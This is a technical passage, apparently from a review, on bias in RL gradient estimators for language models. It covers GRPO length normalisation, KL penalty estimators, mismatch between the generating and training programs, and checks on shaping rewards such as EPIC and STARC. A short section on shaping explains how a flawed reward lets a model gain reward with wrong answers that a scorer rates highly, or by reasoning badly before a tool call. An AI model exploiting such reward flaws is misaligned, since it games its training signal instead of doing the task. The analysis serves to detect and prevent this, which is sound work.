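These experiments suggest that the length bias caused some of the growth in answer length that many researchers had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Answers also grew with Dr. GRPO, which suggests that the bias didn't cause all of the growth. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

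*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer without getting more accurate, or when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. Bay and Yearick are less critical of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they treat as a choice of objective. The division gives more weight to hard prompts, which some developers may want. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, the average success rate on the hardest quarter reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO.

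That result is weak evidence for GRPO. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt never worsened performance on another. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. Unless the learning rates made up for this, larger steps may explain part of the gap.

There seems to be no similar argument for dividing by length. A developer who wants short answers can penalize length directly, whereas dividing by length makes right answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

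### Results where a biased estimator did better

In *Beyond the Mean*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) deliberately change the objective. Their multi-moment policy optimisation (MMPO) minimises the expected number of attempts until the first right answer, counting at most T + 1 attempts. If p is the probability of a right answer and f = 1 − p, this expected number is 1 + f + f² + … + f^T. A small gain in p on a prompt therefore has the weight 1 + 2f + 3f² + … + T·f^(T−1). For T = 4, this weight rises from 1 on prompts the model always solves to 10 on prompts it never solves.

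| Success probability | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, large groups | MMPO, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

Like GRPO, MMPO favours hard prompts, but it does not favour easy ones as well.

The program has to estimate these weights from the group. Inserting the observed failure rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, because the square of an estimate does not average to the square of the true value, and because each answer's weight then depends on its own reward. The unbiased version uses only the other answers and estimates f², the square of the true failure rate, by the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. If five of the other seven answers are wrong, that share is 10/21, or 0.48, while squaring 5/7 gives 0.51.

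The biased version did better than the unbiased one. Zhang and colleagues used it for their main experiments, where it beat GRPO by 0.8 points on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.6 points on one with 4 billion, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The unbiased version with T = 4 scored 1.5 points below GRPO. When they doubled the batch size and the maximum answer length, GRPO scored 47.1, the unbiased version scored 48.3 with T = 4 and 49.2 with T = 3, and the biased version scored 49.5.

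Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to lower variance, which is consistent with the unbiased version improving with more data. But the last difference, 0.3 points, is too small to be strong evidence. Three of the five benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, and Zhang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same five benchmarks.

Gong and colleagues found a clearer case in which correcting a bias makes an estimate worse. They wanted to choose the group size that gives the smallest mean squared error for a fixed total number of answers. Larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the best size depends on how much the gradient varies between prompts (c₁) and how much noise the group baseline adds (c₃):

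G = 1 + sqrt(c₃/c₁).

If c₃ is 49 and c₁ is 1, the best group size is 8. A simple estimate of c₁ from a small sample is too high on average, and subtracting the expected excess removes this bias. But when c₁ is small, the corrected estimate can be close to zero. An estimate of 0.01 instead of 1 would give a group size of 71. Gong and colleagues solve this by penalising group sizes whose error they can estimate only roughly. In their experiments on mathematics and coding, models trained this way did better than those trained with fixed group sizes.

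### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

GRPO's original objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Liu and colleagues leave it out because they see it as a way to keep the policy close to the data on which a reward model is accurate, and a rule-based checker's accuracy doesn't depend on staying near that data. Developers who keep the penalty have to estimate it from sampled text, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the penalty can still give a biased estimate of its gradient.

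Programmers commonly estimate KL(pi‖ref) from a sampled action in one of three ways, known as k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = log(pi/ref),

k2 = ½ · (log(pi/ref))²,

k3 = ref/pi − 1 + log(pi/ref).

The KL divergence is by definition the average of k1 = log(pi/ref) over samples from pi. The average of k3 is the same, because k3 equals k1 plus (ref/pi − 1), and ref/pi averages 1 over those samples. GRPO's original formula uses k3, which is never negative and usually varies less than k1.

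Putting a KL estimate in the loss and differentiating it for each sampled action can give the wrong gradient. The policy affects the KL divergence through both the value of the logarithm and how often each action is sampled, and differentiating a sampled value misses the second effect. For k1, the result is grad log pi, which averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. For k3, the result is (1 − ref/pi) · grad log pi, whose average is the gradient of KL(ref‖pi), the divergence in the opposite direction. For k2, the result is log(pi/ref) · grad log pi, whose average is the gradient of KL(pi‖ref), even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

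Suppose the policy picks each of two actions half the time and the reference policy picks the first action 90 per cent of the time. The averages are then as follows.

| Estimate | Average value | Average slope in the probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.73 | −2.20 |
| k3 | 0.51 | −1.60 |
| Exact KL(pi‖ref) | 0.51 | −2.20 |

Using k3 in the loss also changes the optimum. In the earlier example with beta at 0.5 and a reference policy that picks the better action 10 per cent of the time, the optimal policy picks that action 45 per cent of the time. With k3 in the loss, training settles at 59 per cent.

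The usual remedy for a biased KL gradient is to subtract beta · log(pi/ref) from the reward and treat it as a constant when differentiating. The policy gradient then accounts for how often the policy picks each action and how early tokens affect later penalties. A k2 loss has the correct gradient if it uses the probability of the whole answer, but a separate k2 loss for each token leaves out those later penalties. Both methods assume that the samples come from the current policy, so older data also need importance weights. If GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, the strength of the penalty varies between prompts.

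### When two programs disagree about probabilities

Generating text takes up much of the training time, so developers often use one program, built for speed, to generate the answers and another to compute the gradients. Both use the same model weights, but they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the same token can have slightly different probabilities in the two programs. The data come from the generating program's policy, mu, while the training program differentiates its own policy, pi, so even the first update on a fresh batch is off-policy.

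The example with actions X and Y, which give rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, shows the effect with an exaggerated mismatch. Suppose the training program computes a probability of 0.5 for X, but the generating program picks X 60 per cent of the time. The true slope is 0.2. Without a baseline, the average estimate is 0.6 × 2 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.56. With a baseline of 0.9 it is 0.20, and with a baseline of 2 it is −0.24. The baseline affects the average because the proof that it cancels requires samples from the policy that the training program differentiates.

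PPO's clipping may not help with this mismatch, because if the training program computes both probabilities in the ratio, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, however large the mismatch. The generating program should therefore record each token's probability when it samples the token, so that the training program can apply the importance weight pi/mu. In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.6 for X and 0.5/0.4 for Y, and the average estimate is again 0.2 for any baseline.

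The exact weight is a product over all tokens, so it becomes noisy for long answers. Suppose the log-probabilities of each token differ by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.63, so the weight is typically off by a factor of about 1.9. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 7.4.

Engineers can truncate the weights, as V-trace does, or apply a separate weight to each token, as PPO does, but both methods bring back some bias. They can address the problem more directly by using higher precision or the same numerical routines in both programs to make their results match, although this makes computation somewhat slower.

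### Rewards for individual steps

A single reward at the end of a long answer does not show which steps helped. Many methods therefore reward each step by the change in the estimated probability that the final answer will be right. If that estimate is the potential Phi, the reward for a step from s to s' is Phi(s') − Phi(s), which looks like potential-based shaping with gamma = 1.

For the shaping reward to be potential-based, Phi must depend only on the prompt and the text so far, and the last step must subtract the whole remaining potential. Suppose the estimate used as Phi is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the first step and 0.5 after the second, and the third step completes the answer. The shaping rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, which add up to −0.3 whether the answer is right or wrong. If the program leaves out the last subtraction, the total depends on the final estimate, so a model can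 get more reward by writing a wrong answer that the estimator scores highly. If the estimate changes during training, the earlier rule about pairing arrival and departure values also applies.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, use such a difference to train models that write code to crop or enlarge an image before answering a question about it. They make the model answer once just before it uses the tool and once afterwards. Each answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. They justify this by treating the score as a potential. However, their statement of the theorem requires a potential of zero at the end, and full shaping would also include a reward for the reasoning before the tool call. If Phi₀ is the potential at the start, the complete sums for two answers that both end up right would be as follows.

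| Part of the episode | Right before and after the tool call | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the tool call | 1 − Phi₀ | −1 − Phi₀ |
| Tool call and later reasoning | 0 | 2 |
| End of the episode | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −Phi₀ | −Phi₀ |

TACO uses only the middle row. A model therefore gets more reward if its first answer is wrong and the tool corrects it than if its first answer is already right, which could in principle train it to reason badly before using the tool.

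Group normalisation removes what is left of the guarantee. TACO subtracts the group's mean from these rewards, divides by their standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the answer. It also drops this reward when the tool call turned a right answer into a wrong one, leaving the final-answer reward to penalise the call. If the program had used the complete sums from the table, all answers to a prompt would have the same total, and subtracting the mean would leave zero. This kind of shaping can help only if each token gets credit for the rewards that follow it.

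Normalising the reward of each step separately causes a different problem, because it makes the total reward depend on the number of steps. If the average step reward in a group is 0.05 and the program subtracts it from every step, an answer with four steps loses 0.2 and one with ten steps loses 0.5, so the agent is rewarded for writing fewer steps.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument supports the form of the reward but, because of group normalisation, doesn't guarantee that the whole method preserves the optimal policy. In their tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1 per cent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier model of the same kind. When they rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, the average on five of the benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 67.5. Writing the answer down early could increase the reward under the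 sum, but not under the difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify extra rewards that the designer meant to be negligible. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but four of them get a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if the four short answers had been right and the others wrong. Without the division, the advantages would be only 0.005 and −0.005. *EFRame* (2025) warns that this can reward wrong answers merely for being short, and uses plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

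## Checking a shaping reward before training

A designer can often tell whether a shaping reward F is potential-based before training. The simplest checks need only F and a list of transitions, while others also need the task reward or a small model of the environment. The designer must be able to compute F separately from the task reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts unsafe shaping first in its table of sanity checks for reward functions, and recommends defining the task and shaping rewards separately and reporting the return under each.

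### Solving for the potential

If F is potential-based, some function Phi satisfies

gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s) = F(s,a,s')

for every transition. The designer knows F and gamma, so each transition gives one linear equation in the unknown potentials. Terminal states get a potential of 0, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. A least-squares program then finds the potentials that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The residual is the part of F that these potentials cannot reproduce, and for a potential-based reward it is zero apart from rounding errors.

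In the three-state loop, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads either back to A or to the goal. With gamma = 0.9 and the faulty bonuses of 1 for the first two moves, the loop gives three equations:

0.9 Phi(B) − Phi(A) = 1,

0.9 Phi(C) − Phi(B) = 1,

0.9 Phi(A) − Phi(C) = 0.

The equations for the loop have an exact solution, with potentials of −7.01 at A, −6.68 at B and −6.31 at C. If the data cover only the loop, the bonuses therefore pass the test even though they make the agent circle forever.

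Adding the exit produces the contradiction. Moving from C to the goal earns no bonus and the goal has a potential of 0, so the fourth equation is −Phi(C) = 0, while the loop requires −6.31. No potential satisfies all four equations, but least squares gives the following approximate solution.

| Transition | Bonus | Closest potential-based reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
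| B to C | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C to A | 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| C to goal | 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The residual accounts for 58 per cent of the bonuses' sum of squares. It is spread over all four transitions, so it shows that the bonuses are inconsistent but does not identify which of them to change.

The result also depends on fixing the goal's potential. If the program treats it as a fourth unknown, the equations have an exact solution, with a potential of −7.01 at the goal. The faulty bonuses would then pass the check, even though that terminal potential breaks the guarantee.

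In a deterministic environment, the check cannot detect a faulty shaping reward from the logs of an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, however many episodes they contain. Each state adds one unknown, its potential, and one equation. With gamma below 1, these equations always have a solution, in which the potential of a state is minus the discounted total of F that the agent collects from there. The data must include different actions from the same state, and preferably every way in which an episode can end. Transitions from random actions, or a list that the designer writes by hand, are therefore more useful than the logs of a trained agent.

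When there are too many states to list, the designer can fit a neural network as the potential, but the residual is then harder to interpret. It may be large only because the network cannot represent the right potential, or small because the data contain too few alternative paths to produce a contradiction.

A reward that clearly fails the exact test is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every task. By the converse theorem, it will change them in some task, provided the agent could control which of the possible next states it reaches. But it may be harmless in the task at hand, since the condition that Skalse and colleagues derived for a single known environment also allows many rewards that are not potential-based. The linear test cannot show whether the reward is harmless there because it does not use the task reward.

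### Comparing paths

Another version of the test compares pairs of paths and needs no equation solver. Jenner and colleagues treat potential-based shaping as a discounted counterpart of the gradient in vector calculus. A gradient field has zero curl, which roughly means that it does not push anything round in circles. Their discrete version of the curl uses two different two-step paths with the same start and end, and subtracts one discounted sum from the other:

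[F(s₀,s₁) + gamma F(s₁,s₂)] − [F(s₀,u) + gamma F(u,s₂)],

where u is the middle state of the second path. For potential-based shaping, both sums equal gamma² Phi(s₂) − Phi(s₀), so the difference is zero.

Suppose an agent on a grid earns 1 for each step to the right, −1 for each step to the left and nothing for vertical moves. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping with the column number as the potential. With gamma = 0.9, moving right and then down gives a discounted return of 1, while moving down and then right gives 0.9. The difference, or curl, is 0.1, so the reward is not potential-based. Unlike the least-squares residual, this check shows where on the grid the inconsistency occurs.

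A curl of zero everywhere is harder to interpret because it does not always imply that a potential exists. Jenner and colleagues prove that it does if any two transitions from the same state can be followed by transitions into a common state. An open grid meets this condition because the agent can always step back to where it was. A goal that ends the episode usually violates it. In the three-state loop, the moves from C lead to A and to the goal, which have no next state in common. The loop has no two different paths to compare, so every reward that depends only on the states has zero curl, including the faulty bonuses.

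It may seem simpler to check that F adds up to zero around every loop. That works without discounting, but with discounting the sum over a loop of T steps is

(gamma^T − 1) · Phi(s),

where s is the state in which the loop starts. With the safe potentials of 0, 1 and 2 at A, B and C, a lap gives 0 when it starts at A, −0.27 when it starts at B and −0.54 when it starts at C. A designer who insisted on zero would reject a perfectly safe reward.

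Loops are still useful if we solve for the potential. Dividing a loop's discounted sum by gamma^T − 1 gives the potential its starting state would need, and all loops through that state must give the same value. A path from that state to the end of the episode gives a second value, minus the path's discounted total, which should match the first. This comparison is easy to do by hand and, unlike the curl, detects the faulty bonuses, whose discounted total is 7.01 on the endless loop but 1.9 on the way to the goal.

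### EPIC: comparing rewards without their shaping

The remaining checks use the task reward. One measures how far the full training reward is from the task reward, ignoring differences that cannot matter. It also works for a learned reward if the designer has a trusted reward to compare it with.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the best-known such measure, EPIC (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward R into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping:

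C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + gamma M(s') − M(s) − gamma M₀.

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random state, and M₀ is the average of M over random states. The designer chooses the distributions of states and actions. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s,a,s') and M(s) by 1. The formula subtracts M(s), so the two changes cancel. Similarly, gamma M(s') cancels the effect of changing the potential of s', and the last term removes what remains.

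EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the correlation rho between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

sqrt( (1 − rho)/2 ),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for reward R₂, its regret under reward R₁ is at most

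16 K · ‖R₁‖ / (1 − gamma) · distance,

where ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of the reward. K describes coverage. It must be large enough that K times a transition's probability in the coverage distribution is never below its probability at any time step under either optimal policy. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, K is at most 400. At gamma = 0.9 the bound can therefore be 64,000 times the reward's size times the distance. In practice, EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards than for certifying one of them.

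Even the ranking can fail if the coverage is too narrow. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They compared Mirage with a reward learned by regression on correct labels, and then trained agents on each with nine random seeds.

| | Learned by regression | Mirage |
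|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, transitions from random actions | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| EPIC distance, transitions from an expert | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| EPIC distance, mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |
| True return of the trained agents | −5.5 | −30.4 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2. With transitions from either source alone, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the regression model did, although it produced far worse agents. When both sources were mixed, the expert often got round the wall and the random actions then led away from the goal, so only the mixture covered the distant state well enough.

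EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen, because it draws next states without regard to where the agent can go. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but fewer than 400 are possible if the agent moves one cell at a time. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may give arbitrary values for the impossible ones. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which draws next states from the environment's dynamics. One of DARD's terms can still pair states that no single move connects, so two rewards that agree on every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance.

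When the data lack many transitions, EPIC's sample-based version stops removing the shaping. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested this in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, using a problem with eight states and a constant reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials. The canonical value of a given transition should have been the same in all 1,000 trials. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing. Their measure, SRRD, averages over next states that occur in the data and adds terms that cancel the leftover shaping. It gave more stable values when data were missing, but required more computation than EPIC.

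Some researchers skip the canonical form and correlate the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. This is safe for infinite discounted episodes that all start in the same state, because shaping then shifts every return by the same amount. If the starting state varies, the shift can vary too. In a task with random starting positions, Gleave and colleagues found that this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

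### STARC: distances for one environment

EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, so it can report a large distance between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the task at hand. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the dynamics. One of their canonical forms is

c(R)(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S') + gamma V(S') − V(s) ],

where S' is the actual next state and V is the value function under R of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. This is the advantage of action a under that policy, so potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged. Averaging over S' also removes differences that come only from moving reward among an action's possible next states. STARC then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two scaled rewards.

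In the three-state loop, the agent has a choice only at C. Suppose a fixed policy leaves C for the goal half the time. Under the task reward, which gives 5 at the goal, the advantage of leaving is 1.07 and that of going back is −1.07. The faulty bonuses change these to −0.28 and 0.28. When both pairs of advantages are scaled to Euclidean length 1, they point in opposite directions, so the Euclidean distance between the two rewards is 2, the maximum. If the goal gives 7, the advantages with the bonuses are 0.15 and −0.15, and the distance from the task reward is 0.

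The linear test explains this result. The potentials that solved the three loop equations would give a reward of 6.31 for moving from C to the goal. We can split the training reward into potential-based shaping, which includes this 6.31, and a remainder at the goal. If the goal reward is 7, the remainder is 0.69, so the agent has the same task with a much weaker reward. If the goal reward is 5, the remainder is −1.31, so the agent is effectively penalized for reaching the goal. The bonuses fail the linear test in both cases but do harm only when the goal reward is 5.

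The loop allows only distances of 0 and 2 because it contains a single choice, but larger tasks produce values in between. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order. For other cases, let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two rewards. If a switch from policy pi₁ to pi₂ does not lower J₂, then

J₁(pi₁) − J₁(pi₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · distance,

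where the constant U does not depend on the two rewards. There is also a lower bound of the same form. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant L times the same range and distance. A large distance therefore means that optimising the wrong reward could do real damage in this environment. EPIC provides no such lower bound, and its upper bound grows with the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same.

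STARC also did better in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. With an unsuitable method of scaling rewards and measuring the distance between them, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form dropped to 0.05.

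Sampling error makes the distance hard to use as a pass-or-fail test. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues added random potential-based shaping to the true reward, so the exact distance was 0, but their estimate was 0.90. The estimate sums absolute values, so noise always increases it. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. A designer could calibrate the measure by first adding shaping from a known potential to the task reward and treating the estimated distance as the noise level.

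These comparisons also require estimating the value function V. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much work as training an agent, which the comparisons were supposed to avoid. The objection is weaker for a designer who has a simulator and needs V for only one simple, fixed policy.

### Solving a small copy of the task

The most direct check is to build a version of the task small enough to solve exactly, then use a planning algorithm to compute the optimal policies with and without the shaping reward and compare them. The comparison should cover every optimal action in every state. If shaping makes one of two equally good actions worse, a planner that returns only one policy may return the same one in both cases.

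*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies such a check to a method that uses a language model's score of the agent's progress as the potential. The test task has three states in a row. Moving forward twice ends the episode with a reward of 1, while the other action gives a reward of -0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With gamma = 0.9, always moving forward is best and has a return of 0.9. The paper compares all four deterministic policies under each of four potentials.

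| Potential | Best return with shaping | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.90 | always forward |
| 1 everywhere | 0.71 | always forward |
| Sign-flipped | 1.40 | always forward |
| Large and misleading | −5.05 | always forward |

The best policy never changed, but the second row shows a mistake. A potential of 1 at the start should lower the return by 1, to −0.10. The reported 0.71 is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the program must have kept a potential of 1 at the terminal state instead of setting it to 0. The mistake did not change the best policy because none of the four potentials made finishing unattractive enough. A potential of −2 at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere would have changed it, since finishing would then return 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, while moving back and forth forever between the first two states returns −0.47. Comparing the values as well as the policies would have exposed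 the error.

The small task also has no subgoals, whereas the potential in the full method depends on the agent's current subgoal. The published formula uses the old subgoal in both shaping terms, even on a step that completes it. The next step then subtracts the potential for the new subgoal, which does not cancel the potential just added. If the potential is 1 for the completed subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent keeps a reward of 0.9 each time it completes a subgoal. The check could not detect this without subgoals, and Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their training runs to save computing time. A small copy should therefore run the same reward code as the real task and include every event that changes the potential, such as a new subgoal, a time limit or a restart.

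Comparing action values gives an earlier warning than comparing policies. If shaping shifts the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts, it is not potential-based. It may also have removed most of the difference between those values, as the bonuses of 0.7 did in the three-state loop, so a small change in the environment could change which action is preferred.

For the same reason, it helps to solve several variants of the copy. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal policy under one reward takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cliff with a penalty of 4, while the optimal policy under the other does not. A designer who solved only the version without slipping would conclude that the two rewards were interchangeable.

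## Testing whether a gradient estimator is biased

A program may estimate the gradient with a systematic error even when the reward is sound. To measure this error, an engineer can freeze the policy and everything else that learns, such as the critic, and obtain a reference value for the true gradient. The program then computes many independent estimates from fresh data. If their average differs from the reference by much more than the standard error of the difference, the estimator is biased.

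Testing for bias starts with choosing the objective whose gradient will serve as the reference. For example, an estimator that omits the factor gamma^t will fail a test against the gradient of the discounted return, and it may not follow the gradient of any objective.

### A worked example

Actions X and Y give average rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, each reward is equally likely to be 0.5 above or below its action's average, and the policy picks X half the time. The true slope of expected reward with respect to the probability of picking X is 0.2. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct program produces estimates of 1.2 and −0.8 equally often, so they average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. If a fault adds 0.1 to every recorded reward for Y, the estimates average 0.1, but their standard deviation is still about 1.

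The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of estimates. After 100 estimates it is 0.1, as large as the bias, so the fault could easily pass for bad luck. After 10,000 it is 0.01, and the fault is obvious. If the engineer raises the alarm at 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false alarm one time in 20, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias requires about

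7.8 · (standard deviation / bias)²

estimates, or roughly 800 here. A bias of 0.01 would take about 80,000.

Passing the test does not prove that an estimator is unbiased. After 10,000 estimates, the engineer can conclude only that any bias is probably below about 0.02, a tenth of the slope. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. For example, PPO's clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, so testing that update cannot detect the bias that clipping causes later.

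If the reference is also an estimate, its noise adds to the noise in the comparison. Comparing the faulty program with a correct one on separate data takes about 1,600 estimates from each. If both programs instead run on the same actions and rewards, they agree whenever the agent picks X and differ by 0.2 whenever it picks Y. The difference then averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so by the same formula about eight samples are enough.

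### Where the reference comes from

In a small problem, the engineer can compute the true gradient exactly. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* does this for a chain of three states and plots the relative error of the estimate against the amount of data. The bias is the error that remains however much data the program uses. With a discount parameter close to 1, the estimates are noisier but settle closer to the true gradient.

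In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested KL penalties on a two-parameter model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, for which the exact gradient has a formula. They ran 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each. The bias was low when they put the k1 estimate in the reward, but high when they put k1 in the loss or k3 in either place.

Finite differences need no formula for the gradient. The engineer measures the average return with a parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered, and computes

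[ J(theta + h) − J(theta − h) ] / 2h.

The finite-difference estimate does not use the program's baseline, critic or normalisation, so it can expose mistakes in any of them. But it is very noisy. In the example, with p set to 0.4 and 0.6, a standard error of 0.01 takes about 130,000 episodes at each value. Using the same random numbers for both policies, so that they usually pick the same action and have the same luck with payoffs, reduces this to about 1,600 pairs of episodes. A smaller h increases the noise when the episodes are independent, while a larger h adds error if J is curved.

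The test must sample actions separately from each policy it compares. Reusing the old actions after changing theta checks only whether the software differentiates the loss correctly. A k1 penalty in the loss passes that check even though its expected gradient is zero.

Changing parameters one at a time is impractical for a network with millions of them. The engineer can instead move all the parameters a short way in one direction and compare the change in J with the change that the average gradient estimate predicts. Testing only a few directions may miss a bias that lies in others.

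The remaining option is to use a very large sample from an estimator known to be unbiased. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used about two million episodes for each reference gradient in two simulated control tasks. They split the episodes in half and compared the gradients from each half. The agreement implied that the combined reference had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the true gradient.

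Such precision takes a lot of compute for language models. In *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026) averaged eight REINFORCE estimates, each from 512 answers per problem. The variance of this reference gradient was still between 7 and 66 per cent of its squared length.

### Many parameters at once

With many parameters, it is tempting to report the squared distance between the average estimate and the reference as the squared bias. On average, however, this distance is

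‖bias‖² + V/K + V_ref,

where V is the variance of one estimate summed over all parameters, K is the number of estimates, and V_ref is the variance of the reference. With 1,000 parameters, a variance of 1 for each, and 100 estimates, an unbiased estimator has an expected squared distance of 10 even from a perfect reference. The engineer can estimate the two noise terms and subtract them.

Ardywibowo and colleagues report the uncorrected distance and warn that noise in the reference inflates it. They compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions after seeing extra information such as the solution. Using 32 estimates per batch of problems, they found that GRPO's error was mostly variance. Plain self-distillation had low variance, but its average gradient moved further from the reference during training. Both measures depend on the gradient's length,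 so multiplying a loss by a constant changes them even though the gradient's direction stays the same.

### Why a single cosine is not enough

Many optimisers largely ignore the length of the gradient, so researchers often compare only the directions of two gradients, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It does not detect errors of scale. For example, a baseline that includes the sample's own reward shortens the gradient but leaves the cosine at 1, although *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) classes this estimator as biased.

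Noise causes a more serious problem, because it lowers the cosine just as bias does. Wei and colleagues derive an approximation for the average cosine between a batch gradient and the true one,

c / sqrt(1 + nu/B),

where B is the batch size and c is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient. The noise scale, nu, is the variance of the estimate from one episode divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Suppose an unbiased estimator has c = 1 and nu = 1,000, while a biased but less noisy one has c = 0.8 and nu = 100.

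| Batch size | Unbiased estimator | Biased estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.80 |

With batches of 1,500, both cosines are 0.77. Only the larger batches show that one estimator approaches the true direction while the other levels off.

When both gradients are noisy, the cosine falls further. Two independent batches of 1,500 have an expected cosine of about 0.60 whether both come from the unbiased estimator or one comes from the biased estimator. To tell these cases apart, the engineer can also measure each estimator's self-cosine, the cosine between two independent batches from the same estimator, which is about 0.60 for the unbiased estimator and 0.94 for the biased one. Dividing the cosine between two estimators by the geometric mean of their self-cosines gives 1 when both are unbiased and 0.8 when one is biased. *When Does Training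 on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?* (Ji, 2026) also corrects for sampling error when comparing gradients from full-size and reduced images in the training of an image generator.

*GradAlign* (2026), which uses gradient cosines to select training problems for a language model, illustrates how unreliable uncorrected values can be. It computed the cosines twice with different random seeds, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 answers per problem and 0.79 with 512.

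Wei and colleagues used their formula to separate bias from noise in PPO and GRPO. In a simulated running task, PPO's average gradient always pointed further from the true direction than GRPO's, but PPO was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. This fits their training results on mathematics problems, where the best version of PPO beat GRPO by about 2 to 3 percentage points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO did at least as well as every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. They tested this explanation against measured gradients only in control tasks, so it is plausible but unconfirmed for language models.

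### The case of action-dependent baselines

In 2017 and 2018, several teams presented policy-gradient methods with baselines that depend on the action. They reported faster learning and attributed it to a large reduction in variance without bias. Tucker and colleagues first asked how much variance such a baseline could remove.

The variance of the gradient estimate has three sources: the states the agent visits, the action it picks in each state, and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the variance due to the choice of action. In the example with X and Y, an ordinary baseline already removes that part, so only the noise in the payoffs remains.

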